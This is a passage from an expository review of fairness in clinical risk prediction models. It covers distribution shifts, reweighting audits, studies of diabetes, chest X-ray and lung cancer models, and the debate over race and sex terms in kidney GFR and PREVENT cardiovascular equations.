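Covariate and outcome shift apply when the predictors cause the disease, as when a model forecasts diabetes from age and weight. Label and presentation shift apply when the disease causes the predictors, as when a model diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray. In both cases, Pfohl and colleagues assume that some unrecorded factor is more common in one group than in another, and do not treat race or sex as a direct cause.

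The next table shows which properties the best possible model is guaranteed to have. "Equal risk" means people with the same score have the same risk in every group. "Equal errors" means the model meets equalised odds at any threshold.

| | Equal risk, group not a predictor | Equal risk, group a predictor | Equal errors, group not a predictor | Equal errors, group a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
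| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |

Equal error rates are guaranteed only under label shift and when the model is not given each person's group. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 10% of the first and 20% of the second ill. In both groups, an X-ray sign appears in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. A model that is not given the group assigns everyone with the sign a risk of 59%. At a threshold of 50%, it flags all of them, so sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 10% in both groups. But the true risk for people with the sign is 47% in the first group and 67% in the second. A model that is given the group will get both risks right and, at the same threshold, flag nobody in the first group.

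Pfohl and colleagues assume throughout that accurate prediction serves every group's interests, which may not be true when treatment is limited.

### Checking whether a known difference explains a gap

An auditor who suspects that age explains a gap in error rates can test this by reweighting the population. Suppose a model misclassifies 30% of people aged 60 and over and 10% of younger people. Older people make up 30% of the population but 70% of group E. The model's error rate is 16% in the whole population. To find the error rate that group E's age mix alone would produce, the auditor gives each older person in the population a weight of 70/30 and each younger person a weight of 30/70. The weighted error rate is 24%. If group E's actual error rate is also 24%, its age mix explains the whole gap between the group and the population. If it is 29%, five of the 13 points remain unexplained.

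With many predictors, the auditor trains a second model to estimate how likely someone with given predictors is to belong to group E, and uses that probability as the weight. Pfohl and colleagues show that this is a test of conditional independence, meaning that once we know one thing about people, such as their age, their group tells us nothing more about their scores or outcomes. The choice of what to weight by determines the question:

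- Weighting by the predictors tests whether people with the same predictors have the same risk in every group, provided that group is not itself a predictor.
- Weighting by the risk score tests whether people with the same score have the same risk in every group.

A poor model can pass both tests. If a model fits older people badly, it will do so in every group, and weighting by age will appear to explain a gap that a better model might have closed. A model that gives everyone the same score can also pass the score-based test if the base rates are equal.

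The method also fails when the predictors almost perfectly identify a person's group. In that case, hardly anyone outside group E resembles its members, so the weighted population consists almost entirely of group E. The comparison will then find no unexplained gap, whatever the real cause.

### When illness affects who is in the data

As with volunteer cohorts, a model can still be accurate for people missing from the data if their chance of being included depends only on the model's predictors. The problem is more serious when illness affects who is included.

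Pfohl and colleagues simulated two such cases. In one, ill people had an 80% chance of entering the data and healthy people a 40% chance, whatever their group. A true risk of 20% then appears as 33% in the data. A model trained on these data overestimates risk, but equally in both groups. In the other, healthy people had an 80% chance of entering, while ill people had a 50% chance in the first group and a 25% chance in the second. A true risk of 20% then appears as 14% in the first group and 7% in the second.

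As with missed diagnoses, both models will appear perfectly calibrated in an audit that uses the same data, and the error can be detected only with outside information.

### An experiment with census records

Pfohl and colleagues also tried their methods on Californian census records from 2013–2018. One model predicted which of 950,197 working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. Another predicted which of 729,432 people on low incomes had public health insurance. Base rates varied widely between groups. For example, 20% of Hispanic workers and 50% of White workers earned more than $50,000, and 29% of Asian people and 51% of Black people in the second dataset had public insurance.

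Adding race and ethnicity to the predictors improved the income model only slightly, and differences in the other predictors explained more of the performance gaps. This pattern is closer to covariate shift. Adding them to the insurance model improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other predictors generally did not explain the gaps. People with the same recorded characteristics therefore had different chances of being insured, depending on their race or ethnicity.

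The income model also gave miscalibrated scores to people recorded as "other", who were less than 1% of the data. Adding race and ethnicity as a predictor did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's small share of the data may have caused the miscalibration. If so, the dataset contained a gap that came from a faulty model as well as gaps that came from differences between populations.

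### A diabetes model that ranks older people poorly

A recent audit of a diabetes model shows how easily a gap in error rates can be misread. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues trained a model on 15,685 NHANES participants and tested it on 1,285,783 respondents to the BRFSS telephone survey. The model uses eight predictors that need no blood test: age, sex, race or ethnicity, BMI, smoking, physical activity, past heart attack and past stroke.

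| Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|
| NHANES | 0.794 |
| BRFSS, everyone | 0.717 |
| BRFSS, ages 18–39 | 0.742 |
| BRFSS, ages 40–59 | 0.728 |
| BRFSS, ages 60 and over | 0.607 |

Part of the fall from 0.794 to 0.717 may be due to differences between the two surveys' data. Only the NHANES label includes undiagnosed diabetes. Physical activity was the model's third most influential predictor, but 25% of NHANES participants counted as active, compared with 76% of BRFSS respondents. Pall and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to differences in how the surveys measure activity.

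They call the result for older people ethically troubling because the group with the most diabetes gets the least accurate ranking. They suggest oversampling older people in training. But older people were not scarce in the training data, where the average age was 49 with a standard deviation of 18.6 years. A low AUC does not by itself show that a group was poorly represented.

Age was the model's most influential predictor, so risks vary less within an age band and people are harder to rank. Riley, Ensor and colleagues describe the general effect in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* (2016). For one heart disease model, the C statistic (equivalent or closely related to the AUC) rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of participants' ages.

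A narrow age range cannot be the whole explanation, because the 18–39 band is narrow too. Age also becomes less informative later in life. In the CDC figures given earlier, diabetes is about four times as common at 45–64 as at 18–44, but only about one and a half times as common at 65 and over as at 45–64.

Other predictors also seem to become less informative with age. *Prediction of Five-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in People with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a separate model for each of four age bands, and no model used age as a predictor. The C statistic still fell from 0.727 in people under 45 to 0.673 in the oldest group. In a study of American nurses, *Validation of a risk prediction tool for coronary heart disease*, the C statistic fell from 0.71 in those aged 55 and under to 0.59 in those over 70. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin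 Treatment* found a similar decline with age in England. A meta-analysis, *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, found that C statistics tended to be lower in studies with older participants.

A decline of this kind can sometimes be avoided. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* compared an existing algorithm with a model that used a fuller set of predictors. Among adults under 70, their C statistics differed by no more than 0.03. Among older women, the fuller model's C statistic was 0.78 and the existing algorithm's was 0.70. Better predictors might likewise help the diabetes model rank older people by risk.

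Checking the model's calibration by age would show whether it is wrong about older people, but Pall and colleagues do not report this. Riley and colleagues give an example with two heart disease formulas tested on 1.1 million British women. Both predicted almost exactly the right total number of cases. But the Framingham formula overestimated risk at ages 40–64 and underestimated it at 70–74, while the British formula, QRISK2, was accurate at every age.

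Pall and colleagues' model overestimated risk in the BRFSS as a whole. Among people with a predicted risk above 50%, only 40–45% reported diabetes. That figure leaves out undiagnosed cases, which probably explains part of the gap. The training method may explain more, because it gave extra weight to participants with diabetes, which raises the predicted risks.

### Errors in the diabetes audit

At least one of the published figures must be wrong. Pall and colleagues report an AUC of 0.723 for men (95% confidence interval 0.721 to 0.725) and 0.712 for women (0.710 to 0.714), and they report that the difference is not significant (p = 0.142). Intervals this narrow imply that the gap is more than seven times its standard error, so the p-value should be far below 0.001. The interval for everyone (0.712 to 0.722) is also wider than the interval for either sex, although a larger sample should give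 a narrower one.

The positive predictive value is wrong too. In NHANES, the model had a sensitivity of 76.2% and a false positive rate of 30.5%, and 18.5% of participants had diabetes. The positive predictive value should therefore be

(0.762 × 0.185) / (0.762 × 0.185 + 0.305 × 0.815) = 36%

The published value is 43.8%. Both that figure and the published share of unflagged people who were healthy would be correct if about 24% of participants had diabetes, so the researchers may have calculated them from a different sample. The age gap is probably real, because it is wide and matches the pattern in other studies, but its exact size is uncertain.

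The audit also contains no results by race, because 44.2% of BRFSS respondents had no recorded race or ethnicity in the researchers' data. This probably reflects how they prepared the data rather than how many people refused to answer. CDC's *Summary Matrix of Calculated Variables (CV) in the 2022 Data File* lists race groups based on an imputed race variable, in which CDC fills in missing answers. CDC also renamed some race variables in 2022, according to its *Calculated Variables in the 2022 BRFSS Data File* (2023), and the new names could cause gaps when researchers combine several years of data.

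The missing data could also affect the other results. Pall and colleagues replaced missing categories with the most common one. If they did this for race, they counted nearly half of the respondents as members of the largest group, whatever their actual race.

### Chest X-rays and a shared threshold

The diabetes model ranked patients better in some age groups than in others. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern by race in models that read chest X-rays. They combined each of nine publicly available image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, with a logistic regression model for each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia. Each of the 117 models used one threshold for all patients, set to give a sensitivity of 80%.

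Two American hospitals had recorded patients' race. The table compares the racial groups with the highest and lowest values in each hospital.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Typical difference in AUC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Typical AUC difference needed for significance | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
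| Typical difference in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |

Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed findings. Among patients under 40 in the first hospital, the models' typical false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. The models detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. This happens when one group's scores are lower overall but the model ranks patients about equally well within each group.

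The results do not show that ranking was equal. In the first hospital, a typical model would have needed an AUC gap of more than 0.08 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a substantial difference. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from both hospitals, the racial gap in AUC became significant in 40 models. They point out that a racial difference in pooled data can be a difference between hospitals. For example, all the Hispanic test patients came from one hospital. But pooling also makes small gaps easier to detect, so some of the 40 gaps may be real differences in ranking.

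Under the framework of Pfohl and colleagues, the false positive rates would have been equal if the groups had differed only in how common each finding was, because the models did not use recorded race. Since the rates differed, either the images of people without the finding or the labels must also have differed between groups. The labels are a possible cause because the researchers counted a finding as absent whenever a report did not mention it.

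Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that hospitals should examine the threshold before retraining a model. But hospitals should first check calibration by race, which the paper does not report. If the scores are too low for one group, a lower threshold for that group would correct the error. If the scores are already calibrated, separate thresholds would create the unequal treatment described earlier.

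They also trained 22 encoders of their own, some of them on equal numbers of images from each of five racial categories. The typical gap in false positive rates, averaged across the two hospitals, was 9.6 points with racially balanced data and 8.9 points without balancing. An untrained encoder with random settings had a gap of 9.3 points. Balancing the encoder's training data therefore did not reduce the gap, but the experiment did not test balancing the data for the final logistic regression.

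### Accounting for medical differences in lung screening

Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, tested whether medical differences between groups could explain performance gaps in lung cancer models. They used 5,911 CT scans, 581 of them showing cancer, from a US trial that screened heavy smokers aged 55 to 74. When they found a gap, they identified the ten risk factors whose frequency differed most between the groups. They then compared the groups again among people with each factor and among people without it. If the gap persisted in either subset, they concluded that the factor did not explain it.

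The Sybil model had an AUC of 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men, although men made up 58% of the participants. More men (34%) than women (13%) had worked without a mask in jobs that endanger the lungs. Among people who had done such work, the AUC was 0.79 for both sexes. Among the rest, it was still 0.89 for women and 0.82 for men, so this exposure did not explain the gap.

Only height made a difference to the gap, which shrank to about 0.04 and was no longer significant among people of similar height. Gaur and colleagues reject height as a medical explanation because it has no strong link to lung cancer. The comparison is also weak because 76% of men but only 6% of women were taller than 68 inches, leaving few tall women or short men to compare.

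Another model, Venkadesh21, detected 39% of cancers in scans from Black participants and 69% in scans from White participants, at a threshold where 10% of all cancer-free scans were false positives. None of the risk factors explained the gap, and Gaur and colleagues call it unfair. But only 28 of the scans with cancer came from Black participants. The model detected 11 of them, and the confidence interval for the 39% runs from about 20% to 60%. The audit included 126 comparisons of sensitivity and specificity, and the gap would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

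The published figures nevertheless suggest a fault in the model. Cancer was present in 15% of scans from Black participants and 10% of scans from White participants, but the model flagged about 12% of scans from Black participants and 16% of scans from White participants. If its scores had been calibrated in both groups, they would have been higher on average for Black participants, and we would usually expect the model to flag a larger share of their scans.

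Gaur and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of Black participants in the training data, about 3%. Their design gives only weak support for this. They chose two models trained on the same trial so that a gap in both would suggest a problem with the data, and a gap in only one would suggest a problem with how its developers built it. One of the models, Sybil, had almost the same AUC for Black and White participants. Its sensitivity was lower for Black participants (43% against 59%), but with so few cancers this could be chance.

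Checking one risk factor at a time also cannot rule out that the gap comes from a combination of factors, or from one that nobody recorded. The trial accepted only people who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years, which excluded many Black Americans who develop lung cancer after smoking less. The gap could be different among them.

### An order for the checks

The order of the checks matters because a fault in the data can make a later check misleading. An auditor who has found a gap could proceed as follows:

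1. Check that the gap is larger than chance would produce. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends reporting statistical power and any correction for multiple tests, not just the size of the gap. Auditors should also count patients rather than images. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled patients' race at random, 52% of tests for a gap in false positive rates were significant if they treated each image as independent, but only 5% if they kept each patient's images together.
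2. Check the labels, the predictors and who is in the data. Missed diagnoses and selective participation can make the remaining checks give wrong answers. A validation subsample can reveal missed cases.
3. Compare like with like. The auditor should repeat the comparison within each hospital and age band, or use weights. In the X-ray study, gaps in AUC between patients with different types of insurance were significant in 59 models within hospitals, but in none within age bands, although the smaller samples also made gaps harder to detect.
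4. Check calibration in each group, especially near the threshold. If the data are sound and the same score means different risks in different groups, the model is wrong for at least one of them. Neher and Wolfson note that the groups need not be defined by the model's own predictors, so an auditor can check calibration by income even if the model does not use it.
5. If the scores are calibrated, calculate the error rates they imply. Expected sensitivity is the sum of the flagged people's scores divided by the sum of everyone's scores. For group C, this is (400 × 16%) / (400 × 16% + 600 × 6%) = 64%. If the expected and observed figures agree in each group, the gap reflects how risk is spread, given the predictors.
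6. Test whether a better model would narrow the gap. The auditor can add predictors, allow their effects to differ between groups, or train on more people from the group with the higher error rate. If none of this helps, the remaining gap probably reflects differences between the populations that the available measurements cannot resolve.

Some gaps will remain unexplained. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for groups on which models performed poorly and found some that matched no recorded medical, demographic or imaging factor. Even without an explanation, a hospital can send patients in the affected group to a specialist for review and monitor the model's results for them separately.

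## Using or removing race and sex as predictors

Giving a model each patient's race is often the easiest way to correct risk scores that are too low for one racial group. American medicine, however, has mostly been moving away from using race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions are abandoning tools that use it. Dozens of tools still used race in March 2026, according to Oza's *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (2026). The effect of dropping race depends on what the other predictors measure and on whether a higher score gets a patient more care or less.

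### What a model loses without race

Suppose that groups A and B are equal in size, and that among people of a certain age and weight, 2% of group A and 6% of group B have diabetes. A race-aware model, which includes race as a predictor, can give each group its own risk. A race-free model has to give everyone the average of 4%, which is two percentage points too high for group A and two too low for group B. If a clinic offers a blood test to people with a predicted risk of at least 5%, the race-free model would lead it to test none of them, even though group B's true risk is 6%. With a threshold of 3%, the clinic would test everyone, including group A, whose true risk is too low to need the test.

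Dropping race does no harm if the other predictors account for the difference in disease rates between groups. This would be the case if group B has more diabetes only because more of its members have high blood pressure, and the model includes blood pressure.

How developers remove race also affects the estimates. If they delete the race term from a finished formula without refitting it, the formula calculates everyone's risk as if they belonged to the reference group. If that is group A, everyone in the example gets a risk of 2%, which is four points too low for group B. Refitting the formula without race gives everyone the average of 4%, which is two points too low for group B.

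### Why the other predictors still carry race

A model without a race field can still learn racial differences from anything associated with race. Suppose the model in the example also knows which of two neighbourhoods a person lives in:

| | Members of group A | Members of group B | Race-free estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 100 | 2.4% |
| South | 100 | 900 | 5.6% |

The average estimate is now 2.7% for group A and 5.3% for group B, much closer to the true values of 2% and 6%. This is why Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt could remove race and gender from their census model with little loss of calibration.

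The estimates improve only on average. The 100 members of group B who live in the north get an estimate of 2.4%, which is further from their true risk of 6% than the earlier 4%. The model uses neighbourhood as a rough proxy for race, and the proxy is wrong for people who live among the other group. If the extra risk came from the neighbourhood itself, for instance from polluted air, the estimates would be right for everyone who lived there.

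Removing race as a predictor does not remove all information about race from a model, and it does not prevent racial bias. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, but it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill White patients because it predicted health care costs.

### The race term in kidney equations

The most disputed race term was in a formula that estimates kidney function rather than one that predicts disease. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly takes an infusion and timed samples, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A higher creatinine level in the blood gives a lower estimate.

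Two widely used equations for estimating kidney function, measured as glomerular filtration rate (GFR), multiplied the estimate by a fixed factor if the patient was Black. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the history of this adjustment. The factor was 1.21 in the MDRD equation of 1999 and 1.159 in the CKD-EPI equation of 2009. If a patient who is not Black had an estimated GFR of 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine would have an estimate of 22 with the MDRD equation and 21 with the CKD-EPI equation.

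That difference could affect when a patient began to wait for a transplant. Patients who are not yet on dialysis need a GFR below 20 to gain priority on the US waiting list, according to researchers at CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Only the first patient in the example would qualify.

The factor came from an observation in the study data that Black participants had higher creatinine than White participants with the same directly measured GFR. The MDRD researchers suggested greater muscle mass as the reason, but Mohottige and colleagues find the supporting studies badly flawed because they used convenience samples and measured muscle poorly. The racial categories were also crude. Study staff assigned them by skin colour and counted 87 Hispanic, 17 Asian and 23 "other" participants as White.

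Evidence from other countries counts strongly against a biological explanation. If the factor reflected something shared by all people of African descent, it should work in Africa, but the equations performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana. The factor also substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe.

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the question. It recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation, refitted without race, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the 2021 formula:

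GFR = 142 × min(c/κ, 1)^α × max(c/κ, 1)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 if female

Here c is creatinine in mg/dL. The constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. When creatinine is above κ, the first bracketed term equals 1 and has no effect.

### What the new kidney equation costs in accuracy

*CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the 2021 equation slightly overestimates GFR in people who are not Black and underestimates it in Black people. These are the errors expected from averaging. Simply deleting the race term from the older equations would have led to a larger underestimate in Black adults, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*.

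Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues for keeping the race term because it led to the same treatment recommendations for Black patients and others with the same directly measured GFR. He also cites a projection that the race-free equation would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who are not Black. Some of them might lose treatment they need.

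For Black Americans on average, studies with direct measurements do not support the frequent claim in news reports that the old equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. But an average is a poor guide to an individual whose diet, muscle mass or ancestry differs from that of the study participants, and a 16% or 21% increase could be badly wrong for that person. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as equal treatment. The old equation was meant to treat people with the same average GFR alike, while the new one gives the same result to people of the same age and sex with the same creatinine.

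A better measurement, cystatin C, avoids much of the conflict. The kidneys filter this substance from the blood, as they do creatinine, but its level depends less on muscle and diet. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found that equations combining the two overestimated GFR by an average of 1.8 mL/min in both Black and other participants. The estimate for Black participants is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.1 mL/min too high to 2.6 too low. The cystatin C test is relatively expensive, and many laboratories do not offer it.

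### Transplants after the change

On July 27, 2022, the US transplant network banned race-based equations for listing patients, as Lyden, Miller and colleagues note in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*. From January 5, 2023, it also required hospitals to search old laboratory results for Black patients who would have qualified sooner without the race term, and to credit them with the lost waiting time.

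HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports on a study by Khazanchi and colleagues that compared transplant rates before and after the credits began, using data on 181,314 candidates from January 2022 to June 2025. Hospitals credited 21,119 people with a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black candidates immediately rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), then declined slowly. The rate for everyone else did not change significantly at first, then declined at the same pace. Of those who received credit, 7,484 had a transplant during the study, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

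Other patients showed no clear loss, even though a kidney given to one person is unavailable to another. Black patients were 31% of the candidates, so if every extra kidney they received had come from someone else on the list, the rate for other patients would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. The confidence interval, from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, excludes a loss that large. Khazanchi cautions that more kidneys became available in these years, which may have hidden a smaller loss.

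The study measured the effect of the credits, not of the new equation alone. It shows that thousands of people had lost time on the waiting list because of the race term, but it does not show which equation estimates kidney function better.

The credits also missed more than two-thirds of Black candidates, partly because some learned they had kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, and so had no earlier results to correct. At one transplant centre, 109 of the 274 Black patients eligible for review received credit, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Khazanchi told Oza that the policy favours patients who had regular medical care before they joined the list. It could therefore widen the gap between them and patients who did not.

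### From the pooled cohort equations to PREVENT

In heart disease formulas, race has usually had the opposite effect. The pooled cohort equations use separate formulas for Black and White patients, and they generally estimate a higher risk for a Black patient than for a White patient with otherwise the same risk factors. A higher score leads to more treatment, and KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* warns that doctors may therefore prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients.

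The American Heart Association published PREVENT, the intended replacement, in 2023. It has no race term but keeps separate equations for women and men. It adds kidney function, calculated with the race-free 2021 equation, and covers ages 30 to 79. An optional version also uses a social deprivation index for the patient's zip code, to represent some of the social conditions that race had been a substitute for.

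Gauen, Petito and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, tested both versions on 161,202 members of a Californian health system who were in their thirties. PREVENT predicted only about half of the cardiovascular disease that occurred in Black adults over ten years. The ratio of average predicted risk to observed risk was 0.54 for Black adults (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.65) and between 0.96 and 1.07 for the other groups. PREVENT ranked people by risk about equally well in every group, with C statistics of 0.68 to 0.72.

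Adding the deprivation index did not improve the scores, although Black and Hispanic adults more often lived in deprived areas. Either the index measures neighbourhood conditions too crudely, or the extra risk comes from something else, such as a person's own income or past treatment.

PREVENT predicted that about 0.8% of the Black adults would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years, but about 1.4% did, which is a large relative error but a small absolute one. Both figures are far below the usual treatment thresholds, so correcting the average prediction would change few treatment decisions at this age. The correction would matter more for PREVENT's 30-year predictions, which doctors may use to persuade younger patients to change their habits. The result may not apply to everyone in their thirties, because three-quarters of the health system's members aged 20 to 39 lacked a usable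 set of measurements, and people who have had their cholesterol and kidney function tested may differ from those who have not.

Switching to the PREVENT equations changes far more decisions in older patients. *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effects if treatment thresholds stay the same. About 14.3 million fewer US adults would take statins or be advised to take them, and 2.6 million fewer would qualify for blood pressure drugs. Over ten years, this could lead to 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes. The changes would affect twice as many men as women, and a larger share of Black adults than of White adults.

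Most of this reduction has little to do with race. In *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates Using the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Equations*, Timothy Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024) found that PREVENT cut the average estimated risk among US adults aged 40 to 75 from 8.0% to 4.3%. The estimate for Black adults fell somewhat more steeply, from 10.9% to 5.1%. Estimates fell in every racial group because the older equations overstated risk in all of them, as Yan and colleagues had found in California.

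The number of people who lose eligibility also depends on the threshold, which guideline committees can lower when they adopt a new formula. The 2017 US guideline on high blood pressure used the pooled cohort equations and a threshold of 10%. For patients with mildly raised blood pressure and no other reason for treatment, the 2025 guideline recommends considering their PREVENT risk and starting drugs at 7.5%. Gauen and colleagues tested PREVENT at 3.5%, 5% and 7.5%, thresholds that guidelines use or experts have proposed. Projections that keep the old thresholds therefore exaggerate how many people will lose treatment.

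### How much patients gain from race in diabetes screening

A model's predictions can be clearly wrong for a group without changing many decisions. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used NHANES data to compare diabetes models with and without race and ethnicity. The model without them understated risk for Asian adults and overstated it for White adults, and adding race made the predictions substantially more accurate.

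They then estimated how much patients would benefit if doctors used the race-aware model to decide whom to screen. The gain was surprisingly modest because the great majority of people got the same recommendation from both models, and those whose recommendation changed had risks close to the threshold, where screening and not screening are almost equally good.

The net benefit formula shows why people near the threshold have little to gain or lose. If r is a person's true risk and t is the threshold, the benefit of screening that person, measured in cases found, is

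(r − t) / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, the expected loss from missing the test is equivalent to 0.22 missed cases for someone with a risk of 30%, but only 0.02 for someone with a risk of 12%. Suppose a race-free model gives these two people scores of 25% and 9%. The first still gets the test despite the five-point error, while the second misses it. If 50 people in every 1,000 missed a test in the same way as the second person, the total expected loss would be equivalent to about one missed case.

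In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk* (2024), Coots and colleagues found the same pattern for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. For each disease, at least 95% of people would get the same decision whether or not the prediction used race. They note that race could matter more when a service has limited places and must choose the people at highest risk. Changed decisions near the threshold may then no longer be harmless, because giving a place to one person takes it from another.

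These results weaken the medical case for including race, but they do not rule it out. An average over the whole population can hide a larger loss in a small group whose risk the model badly misestimates. The calculation also assumes that the threshold correctly balances benefit and harm. If missing a case does more damage than the threshold implies, people just below the threshold lose more than the calculation suggests. A race-free model must also be reasonable. The Framingham diabetes model that Cronjé and colleagues tested did not use race, and it wrongly predicted more diabetes in White adults than in Black adults.

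### Race as a correction for poor records

Race can also improve a prediction when another predictor is less reliable in one group. Family history is a standard predictor of colorectal cancer, but people can report it only if their relatives were diagnosed and told the family. Relatives with poor access to doctors may never have been diagnosed.

Suppose that 20% of people in both groups have an affected relative, which raises their risk from 1% to 4%. In group A everyone knows about it, and in group B half do not. Among people who report no family history, the true risk is 1% in group A. In group B, 10 of every 90 such people have an affected relative without knowing it, so the average risk is

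(80 × 1% + 10 × 4%) / 90 = 1.3%

A race-free model treats "no family history" as equally reassuring for everyone, and so understates the risk for these members of group B.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found evidence of this problem in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*. They studied 77,836 adults in the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited mainly people on low incomes in the southeastern United States. Reported family history predicted colorectal cancer better in White participants than in Black participants. A model that left out race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the model's fit and its AUC among Black participants, and put more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

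This argument for using race does not depend on any biological difference between racial groups. But a race term cannot recover the missing family histories. In the example, it could raise the estimate for everyone in group B who reports no family history to 1.3%, which is still too low for the ten with an affected relative and too high for the other 80. Better family records would help distinguish these two groups. Until a clinic has them, developers who leave race out are accepting an error that they know about and could reduce.

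### The arguments over race

Opponents of race terms first argue that racial categories are inconsistent. Mohottige and colleagues point out that "Black" has different meanings in France and the United States, yet researchers combined patients from both countries to test the 2009 kidney equation. A patient with one Black and one White parent may get a different result depending on which race a receptionist records. Supporters can reply that an imprecise predictor may still be useful. Postcodes are also imprecise, and developers can test whether race or postcode improves predictions for the patients the model is meant for.

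A deeper objection is that a race term can make the effects of discrimination look natural. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* quotes a warning from a 2020 article in the New England Journal of Medicine that doctors may treat racial disparities "as immutable facts rather than as injustices". This can hurt patients. For example, if a lung test formula treats lower lung function as normal for Black people, a Black worker with damaged lungs may look healthy. Khazanchi has campaigned for remedies for such patients, since the results can affect their compensation claims.

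Supporters of including race in prediction models argue that it need not stand for biology. Gauen and colleagues note the view that race stands in for social causes of disease, including racism, that the data do not record. On this view, a model that ignores race also ignores the harm those causes have done, and predicts an average risk for a Black patient whose risk is high because of them.

Removing race also leaves those causes in place. The Digital Medicine Society, which publishes guidance for hospitals on replacing race-based tools, accepts this and favours replacing race with relevant social and clinical factors. That would address both sides' concerns if the replacements worked, but the deprivation index in PREVENT did not correct the scores of young Black adults.

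Trust and stigma are harder to weigh. Patients may resent getting a different result because of their race, and some may avoid a doctor who uses such a tool. Others may feel just as badly treated if they learn that a doctor withheld information that would have led to an earlier test. Coots and colleagues' estimates of benefit leave out both reactions. Even a modest loss of trust could outweigh the medical gain if including race changes few decisions, but it would take a much larger loss to justify leaving race out if a race-free model misses many cases in one group.

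How a score affects patients' care also matters. The race term in kidney function equations reduced Black patients' access to transplants, whereas one in a diabetes or colorectal cancer model can get them more tests. An argument against the kidney term may therefore not apply to the others. Neither a ban on all race terms nor a rule to include race whenever it raises accuracy would account for this difference.

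### Why sex is less disputed

Few doctors want to remove sex from these models. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reflects the common view that sex and age are biological variables, while race is a category whose definition has changed over time. Sex is closely linked to muscle mass, hormones and the age at which heart disease usually begins. Medical records also classify sex more consistently than race. The 2021 kidney equation and PREVENT both dropped race and kept sex.

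Including sex as a predictor can have a large effect. For a 60-year-old with creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the 2021 equation gives a GFR of 69 if the patient is a man and 52 if the patient is a woman. A GFR that stays below 60 for three months is enough to diagnose chronic kidney disease, so the same blood test can lead to a diagnosis only for the woman. The estimates differ because women on average have less muscle and produce less creatinine, so the same blood level suggests weaker kidneys in a woman.

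But sex is also a stand-in for muscle mass. A muscular woman may produce as much creatinine as an average man, and the equation will then underestimate her kidney function. The objection to assuming that Black patients have more muscle applies to sex too, though the average difference between men and women is much better established.

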